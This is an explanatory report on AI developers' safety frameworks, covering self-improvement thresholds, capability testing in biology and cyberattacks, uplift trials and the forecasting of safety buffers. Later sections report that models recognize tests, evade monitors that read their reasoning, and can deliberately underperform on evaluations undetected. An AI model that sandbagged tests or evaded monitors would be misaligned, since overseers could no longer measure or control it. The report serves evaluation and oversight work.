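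This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. In the example, half of the year's progress already comes from AI. If the slowdown then ended, perhaps because somebody found a new line of research, progress could rise well above its normal rate with little warning. The policy partly allows for this, because Anthropic would count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

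The policy also no longer has a lower threshold to serve as a first warning. In March 2025 it had one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, separate from the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds or ones that are easier to measure.

### OpenAI's rating of Astra

In November 2026 OpenAI released its first model rated High for self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached it. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the result but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the situations where they matter most.

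OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for the High threshold and, separately, some "additional informational assessments". It also lists tests for the Critical threshold in biology and cyberattacks, but not in self-improvement. Tests on set tasks can support a High rating but not settle it, because the definition concerns how much a whole research staff gets done.

Figures on how researchers use the models are closer to what the definition describes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) converts the running time of coding agents into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

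An hour of an agent's running time is not worth an hour of an engineer's work, so that doesn't amount to three assistants for every researcher. OpenAI evidently didn't treat the two as equal, because it did not give a High rating to the version of Astra it released in September. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An average can therefore hide that many people get much less help than the definition's "every OpenAI researcher" suggests.

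The agents also needed a lot of guidance. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

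The improvement from an intern in September to the equivalent of a mid-career engineer in November may have been smaller than it sounds, since September's model could have been just below the threshold. OpenAI cautions that its measurements are preliminary, that the pace of research probably won't keep up with them, and that its supply of computing power has grown as well. A second part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the day after the new Astra's release, adds a comparison of agent use with labour costs and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. The index is the most relevant to the Critical threshold because it tracks how capable the resulting models are.

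### Anthropic's measures of Claude's share

Anthropic has published a wider range of measures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The other results below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
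| Share of research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work |
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | More than 80% in May 2026 | Some code matters far more than the rest |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Counts quantity; "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
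| Researchers' output with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as much as without AI, in the median answer of 130 staff | People estimated their own gains, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, about 52-fold in April 2026 | People set the goal and the measure of success |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51% of cases in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone off course |

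The 26 percent estimate is the most relevant to Anthropic's threshold for replacing its staff, but it can't simply be read as a quarter of the progress toward that threshold, because leading a project under supervision is different from replacing the supervisor, and the remaining work is probably harder to automate. The ratings also need outside checks, because Epoch AI found models preferring their own work to better work by people.

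Anthropic's results suggest that the hardest part of research to automate is deciding what to work on. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. In one project, agents had to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

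Anthropic responds to this limitation by arguing that most progress in AI comes from incremental work, which Claude is good at, and that great new ideas arrive years apart. If so, research could speed up a great deal while people still choose its direction. The definition based on pace is then likely to matter sooner than the one based on replacing staff.

The figures on pace are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. On that measure, progress is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 times as fast as before, which is close to double. But the measure covers only one kind of ability, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the whole range. Greater computing power may also explain some of the speedup.

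### Whether OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted in May 2026, argues that by the time a model meets the definition it will be too late to act. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the normal rate adds up to two and a half years' worth before OpenAI has to stop. The critique rounds this up to about three years and assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times normal. A gradual increase beforehand would add more. Six months at Anthropic's doubled rate would bring only one year's progress.

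OpenAI's definition allows an earlier trigger, the superhuman research agent. The critique dismisses it because too little time would remain to respond once a model outperformed the best human researchers, and because OpenAI names no test for it. The lack of a test is the more serious objection. A superhuman agent might well appear before progress had sped up fivefold for months, but the framework doesn't explain how OpenAI would recognize one.

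OpenAI's framework treats High as the earlier warning. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. However, High specifically requires only stronger security controls, so a company could meet that requirement and still be unprepared for a fivefold acceleration in AI progress.

Another objection in the critique is that nobody can measure the acceleration. OpenAI does not define a generation of models or explain how to compare one improvement with another. Even for pretraining, where the data are best, Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly algorithms improve has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range.

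This objection applies even more strongly to the lower multiple that the critique recommends, because a twofold change, unlike a fivefold one, is smaller than that threefold uncertainty. The critique estimates the doubling time for task length at about 3.5 months instead of Anthropic's four, and that small difference would raise the speedup from 1.75 to exactly 2. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning than OpenAI's, but it also produces more false alarms and leaves more room for argument about whether a model has crossed it.

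The critique proposes halting when a model can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The proposal replaces a vague description with a number, but current tests can't measure tasks that long. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months is about 330 working hours, or about 20 times as long.

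The remaining complaint is that OpenAI judges self-improvement itself. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Outside organizations had tested that model for dangers in biology and cyberattacks and for deliberate underperformance on tests. Commercial pressure is also strongest for self-improvement, since a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

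OpenAI's September post covers some of the same points as the critique, though it does not mention it. The company published internal data on its research and argued that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its agreements with outside assessors, announced in November, could address the complaint about self-certification if they cover this category.

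### Stealth and situational awareness

Outside evaluators will be less useful if a model can mislead them. A model that does AI research has unusual opportunities to do so, because it may help to train its successor or write the successor's tests. Google DeepMind's tracked level concerns two abilities that a model would need to mislead evaluators. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting where the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

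A model reaches the level when these abilities are strong enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control without added safeguards. Inconclusive tests therefore count towards reaching the level, but the acceleration level requires evidence that progress has actually sped up. After a model reaches the tracked level, the company periodically reassesses the risk, including from use by its own staff. It can accept the risk if the model seems very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous.

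Anthropic's closest counterpart also depends on how people use the model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and conceal their actions. The threshold applies if such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. A model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gave it more access.

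OpenAI has no threshold for these abilities and treats them, like nuclear weapons, as a subject for further research. According to Mowshowitz, the system card that rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement also found that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than the previous Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

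## Testing which level a model has reached

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers turn the threshold into tasks, get the model to perform as well as it can on them, compare the results with what people can do, and judge what the comparison means. The difficulties are clearest in biology, because nobody can run the real task of making a weapon.

### From a threshold to a decision

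OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a novice who wants to make a known weapon and whose main gap is practical skill, so one of the tests for it, TroubleshootingBench, covers laboratory mistakes. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and substantially altered any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions describing an error and the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

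The next step is elicitation. OpenAI runs its capability tests at a model's maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what the model can do, but tests everyday safety at the lowest setting, which is closer to what most users get. For the most sensitive biology tests, it also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests.

The way refusals are scored can change the outcome of a test. One of OpenAI's question sets covers knowledge that only people who have tried a procedure are supposed to have, and a score of 80 percent suggests High capability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, below that mark, if refusals count as wrong answers, and 90 percent if they count as successes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves out refused questions. By that method Astra would have scored about 86 percent, because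 it answered 73.3 percent of the questions and got 63.3 percent of the full set right.

OpenAI gave the TroubleshootingBench questions to 12 independent experts. The 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 percent, became the indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.4 percent, or 63.5 percent with refusals counted as successes.

The last step is the hardest to justify, because the threshold is about what a novice could achieve with the model's help, and no score on a written test converts directly into that. Astra beat most of the experts on the written test, but an expert who gets only a third of such questions right may still make the experiment work by looking things up and trying again. Outsiders can judge the developer's reasoning only if they can see it, so McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a reporting standard called STREAM. It asks developers to disclose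 what each chemical or biological test contains, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision.

### Ruling a level in and ruling it out

Showing that a model has reached a level requires different evidence from showing that it has not.

| | The model fails | The model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test easier than the real task | Good evidence that it is below the level, if testers got the best out of it | Little evidence either way |
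| Test as hard as the real task, or harder | Little evidence, since it might still manage the real task | Good evidence that it has reached the level |

Almost all biology tests belong in the top row. For example, in one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold, a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. This task is more constrained than designing something new, so OpenAI thinks a low score may indicate that the model is not Critical, though a high score would not show that it is.

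This explains why developers increasingly say that they "cannot rule out" a level. As long as models failed the easy tests, developers could rule out a dangerous level. Models now pass many of those tests, and the tests in the bottom row, which would show whether a model has reached the level, are too dangerous or too slow to run. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it treated the model as High in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

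Doubt about which level a model has reached may not last long for cyberattacks, because testers can try them on real software. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating within weeks of announcing that it could not rule that rating out.

Treating a model as dangerous without proof is a sensible precaution, but the phrase "cannot rule out" covers both a model that has only just become too capable for the tests and one that could guide a beginner all the way to a weapon. Developers also have less reason to be cautious at higher levels. A company loses little by assigning a new model to a level whose safeguards it already has, but the next level may require safeguards it has not built.

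In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. They had to explain which threat they were testing for, why the tests would reveal the dangerous ability, how hard they had tried to elicit it, and what they expected from further improvements before the next assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. Its section on AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes makes eight numbered claims, several with supporting claims, and then lists limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

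A company that makes a case for the level a model has reached can consider new evidence and discount a misleading score, but it can also more easily dismiss a score it doesn't like. A test fixed in advance is cruder, but anyone can see whether the model passed.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

Written tests cost the least to run, and models have outscored experts on them for some time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. The model scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the score. It scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions but lower on two other tests,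 one of molecular biology and one of highly specialized knowledge.

These results make it hard to argue that a model lacks the knowledge to help a novice, but they don't show that a novice could use that knowledge. A test question describes the problem clearly, while a beginner with a cloudy flask may not know which details to describe. Partly for this reason, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the benchmark uses raw data because benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

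For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments. A model that could do this well would save researchers much of the trial and error in designing something new. The experiments are harmless substitutes. Three of the four data sets were unpublished, so the model could not have learned their results in training.

| What the model predicts | Score that would suggest Critical | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
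|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily three bat coronaviruses' surface proteins get into the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all four pass marks, and by a wide margin on the last three. On the first test, it did no better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529. By the reasoning in the top row of the earlier table, this is fairly good evidence against a Critical rating. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI regards the pass marks as preliminary. If experts had set the first pass mark at 0.5, both models would have passed that test.

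### Trials with people

The results of uplift trials depend heavily on whether the work takes place on a screen or in a laboratory.

AI models give novices a large uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet were scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

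The largest trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Nobody taught them how, and they had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

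The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial's nine successes in total are too few to tell whether AI helped or hurt the novices, though that phrase is easy to misread as "AI made no difference". The people with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those with only the internet, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If about 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed with only the internet, as the trial's rate implies, that interval allows for anywhere from about 16 to about 172 successes with AI.

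Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the 6.6 percent success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one step. A statistical model combining all five tasks gave an estimated uplift of 1.42-fold for a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after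 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large uplift from these AI models unlikely.

Records of participants' activity help explain the gap between on-screen and laboratory results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Four in ten participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

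The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them are both improving. They also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified the DNA assembly.

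This trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Developers now release new flagship models every few months, so any new trial that takes eight weeks in the laboratory and six months to analyse will also describe models that are out of date. Such trials stay useful longest as evidence of how far scores on written tests overstate what a beginner can do.

### Tests of scientific creativity

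Whether a model can help beginners matters less at the upper thresholds, where the danger is that it could supply the ideas for a new weapon. OpenAI tried several tests for this in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions of these tests.

EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be or which viruses can infect which bacteria. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results the model has not seen, and separately grades how novel the approach is. Separate grades are sensible because a model can predict very accurately with a standard method, or invent a highly original one that doesn't work. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought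 to test for.

Bio-Probe tests scientific judgement. Seven academics supplied 21 results that were not yet public, from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A research team could use a model that was good at this to decide which ideas were worth testing in the laboratory.

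Bio-Probe has only 21 results, which limits what it can show. If each came with one hypothesis and a model judged 15 of them correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 86 percent, so it might be no better than guessing. Unpublished results are valuable because no model can have memorized them, but they are scarce because they haven't been published.

Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance after the start. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so the test is closer to the situation of a rich expert team than a novice in a garage. A simulation also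 includes only the mishaps its designers thought of. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is the most direct evidence on OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, but the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge. The threshold also covers a model that helps an expert develop a new threat, and an expert would ask much more precise questions and recognize a promising answer. The details are too sensitive to publish, so other scientists cannot check the conclusion.

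### Where recent models were placed

| Model | Developer's biological rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | At the lower threshold, for known weapons |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | At the lower threshold, below the upper one |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Below the upper threshold, for novel weapons |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | High, not Critical |

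Each Mythos model has a counterpart called Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the version that everyone can use. A capability rating for one therefore applies to the other.

Anthropic seems fairly sure about the lower threshold and less sure about the upper one. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models concludes "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the upper threshold.

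In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement on the next version but doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because the tests measure only the model being tested, and Anthropic's August risk report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale as one of the limits of its analysis.

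Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating but is "not so confident" that it doesn't, and worries that the model may have recognized the tests or underperformed on purpose. SecureBio also found no distinct step change. The pattern of small gains on some tests and losses on others looks more like ordinary variation than like a model deliberately underperforming on all of them, though the scores alone can't rule that out.

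### How tests mislead

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI is considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and its questions on hands-on knowledge for this reason. A saturated test can't show that a new model falls short of a capability level, since every new model passes it. A replacement test has no record of earlier models' scores and often no agreed pass mark.

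**Flaws in the test.** OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model worked this out because the name of a setting in the test software included the words "single_true". With that clue, a model could get about 20 percent right by guessing, and the pass mark was only 30 percent. Astra nevertheless scored zero, compared with 7.6 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero probably reflects how Astra approached the task rather than a loss of knowledge about proteins. OpenAI has retired the test.

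It also dropped a test that scored DNA designs using another AI model's predictions instead of laboratory results. A model could have raised its score by learning to copy the other model's mistakes.

**Weak elicitation.** In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so the novices weren't drawing out everything the models could do. Professional testers may also miss some of a model's abilities, especially when time is limited. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and share what works.

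Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is. It can therefore undermine a claim that the model is below a threshold, but it matters little if the model passes a hard test.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in actual use, for example by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI looks for signs that a model has recognized a test in its written reasoning, such as considering how someone will grade its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI clarified that this measures only what the model writes down. A model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

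Underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging, threatens a capability rating more directly. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI got these results mainly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can hide an ability but not that it would do so without instruction. Anthropic says in its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

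Like weak elicitation, sandbagging can only lower a score, because a model can't pretend to solve a problem it can't solve unless the test has a flaw it can exploit. Sandbagging could therefore undermine the judgements that models fall short of the upper biological thresholds, which rest mostly on low scores, but not the Critical rating for cyberattacks, because experts watched Astra break into real systems. Testers can make sandbagging harder by training a copy of the model on similar tasks with rewards for success, or by checking whether its scores on dangerous subjects are oddly low compared with its scores on harmless subjects that need the same skills.

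### Best performance and dependable performance

A model's score also depends on whether it has to succeed once or every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, asked each of 18 models every question six times.

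If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of succeeding every time = p^k.

A model's chance of succeeding at least once rises with the number of attempts, while its chance of succeeding every time falls. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. With four attempts at each of the four variants in a group, they succeeded at least once in every group, but got all 16 attempts right in only 85.8 percent of groups on average. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

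The exam probably understates how dependable the models are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Individual people also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set correctly.

For misuse, the relevant measure depends on whether the attacker can recognize a wrong answer. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model gives correct advice on each step 96 percent of the time. A novice who follows all the advice has a 44 percent chance (0.96^20) of completing every step without an error. An expert who spots each wrong answer and asks once more has a 99.84 percent chance of getting correct advice at each step, and a 97 percent chance of getting it for all 20. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, and the expert would gain less if the model repeated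 its mistakes.

Dependable performance therefore matters most for novices in biology, where a mistake may go unnoticed for days and each new attempt takes time and materials. The wrong DNA sequences in the 2025 trial are an example. Best performance matters more for expert teams, and for most cyberattacks, where the attacker can try thousands of times and knows at once when an attempt has worked. A model that breaks into a system in only 1 percent of attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

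Testers who want to rule out a capability level should judge the model by its best performance. An unreliable model may still be dangerous to release, because users can learn to check its answers or someone can write software to check them.

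## Forecasting when the next level will be reached

Even a perfect test shows only what a model can do on the day someone runs it. If a model crosses a threshold the week after a test, its developer may not find out until the next test, and will then need months more to build the safeguards. A developer can allow for this delay by setting a warning level below the threshold, or by estimating when a model will reach the threshold and starting work early. Setting the warning level also requires a forecast, because how far below the threshold it should be depends on how fast models improve. The European Union's code of practice also asks developers to estimate when their models will reach a threshold.

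### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, which is a test result suggesting that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the company next tests for it. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, measured this distance in effective compute, which combines a model's size, training data, computation and algorithms into one figure. The company aimed to test its models after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. It planned to design the tests so that a model would pass them before it came within one such interval of a critical level. The company roughly estimated that a 6-fold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model only 2 to 2.5 times larger.

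Anthropic's first policy, eight months earlier, had also used a 6-fold buffer but required more frequent tests, after every 4-fold growth in effective compute or every three months. A model that narrowly misses the alert is just over 6-fold short of the threshold. It would still be 1.5-fold short at Anthropic's next test, after growing 4-fold, but almost at the threshold at Google DeepMind's, after growing 6-fold, leaving hardly any time to prepare. Google DeepMind said that if safeguards were not ready when a model reached the alert, it would pause deployment or development, or add precautions such as more precise tests.

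Both buffers assumed that a developer could tell how much effective compute separates a model from a dangerous ability. A developer knows how much compute it has used, but not how much more it would take before the model could give competent guidance on virology. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because a fixed margin can only be measured against a fixed test. It kept the 4-fold trigger and lengthened the time limit to six months, but the margin now depended on its staff's informal forecasts, so outsiders could no longer check whether it was large enough.

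Google DeepMind no longer tests at fixed intervals either. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It may test more often, or move an alert threshold, if progress is using up the buffer between that threshold and the critical level. It sets alert thresholds only for critical levels, not for the lower tracked levels.

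### Calculating the buffer

If an ability doubles every d months, tests are t months apart, and safeguards take s months to build after an alert, the alert must be below the threshold by a factor of

buffer = 2^((t + s)/d).

Suppose first that the safeguards are ready, so s is zero. An ability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in the six months between tests. If the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, the alert should be set at about 35 hours. A model that can complete 34-hour tasks at one test, just below the alert, will be able to complete 96-hour tasks at the next.

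If the doubling time falls to two months, the length of tasks that models can manage grows 8-fold between tests, and the alert has to be lowered to 12.5 hours. A developer that keeps it at 35 hours can miss the threshold. A test result of 34 hours would not trigger the alert, but capability would cross the threshold about three months later and reach 272 hours by the next test. The developer could instead keep the alert at 35 hours and test every three months.

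The buffer grows much faster if the developer also needs six months to build safeguards:

| Doubling time | Buffer, safeguards ready | Alert | Buffer, six months to build safeguards | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 | 59 hours | 2.8 | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 35 hours | 8 | 12.5 hours |
| 2 months | 8 | 12.5 hours | 64 | 1.6 hours |

An alert set at 1.6 hours for a 100-hour threshold is nearly useless, because models would trigger it so early that nobody would take it seriously. When progress is that fast, a developer has to build the safeguards without waiting for an alert.

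The formula also depends on capabilities growing steadily and tests being accurate. But capabilities can jump suddenly with a new model, and if testers draw out only half of what a model can do, the buffer has to be twice as large.

### Scores with a ceiling

This calculation works for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of a task, but most test scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that models' average success on apprentice-level cyberattack tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. That is nearly a fivefold rise, and the score cannot rise by the same factor again.

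Converting scores into odds before extrapolating keeps the forecast from exceeding 100 percent. A score of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9 and a score of 50 percent is even odds, so a rise from 10 to 50 percent is a 9-fold rise in the odds. Another 9-fold rise gives a score of 90 percent. The method is less reliable near the top of the scale, where the odds depend on a few tasks. On a 12-task test, a model that solves 11 tasks has odds of 11 to 1, and one that solves all 12 has infinite odds.

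Google's cyberattack alert relied on 12 hard challenges, of which the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, including two through an unintended shortcut. Google had expected the test to become too easy and had helped to develop 13 harder challenges, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, so Google concluded that the model had passed the alert but not reached the critical level.

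That conclusion is reasonable, but one score was almost at its maximum and the other was zero, so neither could show how fast models were approaching the critical level. Counting the stages a model completes within each attack would show progress before it first completes a whole attack.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025) reached Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. In September the company revised its framework to measure expected harm more directly. In November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the revised alert, although the model did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions.

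The revised measure may well be better, but nobody can follow a trend across two models if the company changes the alert between them. The current framework also lets the company update an alert after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the first alert was too low, but it could also become a way to delay safeguards. A developer that changes an alert should therefore report the next model's result against both the old and new alerts.

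### Trends, surveys and threat models

The easiest way to forecast is to extend a trend in an index of general ability or in the length of task that models can complete. For example, the proposed limit for self-improvement, two months' work, is about 20 times the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 4.4 doublings. At Anthropic's figure of four months per doubling, models would reach that limit about a year and a half after METR's measurement. At the earlier pace of seven months per doubling, it would take two and a half years. Anyone can check such a forecast, but it only predicts a score, and someone still has to work out how dangerous a model with that score would be.

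Surveys can estimate the danger directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

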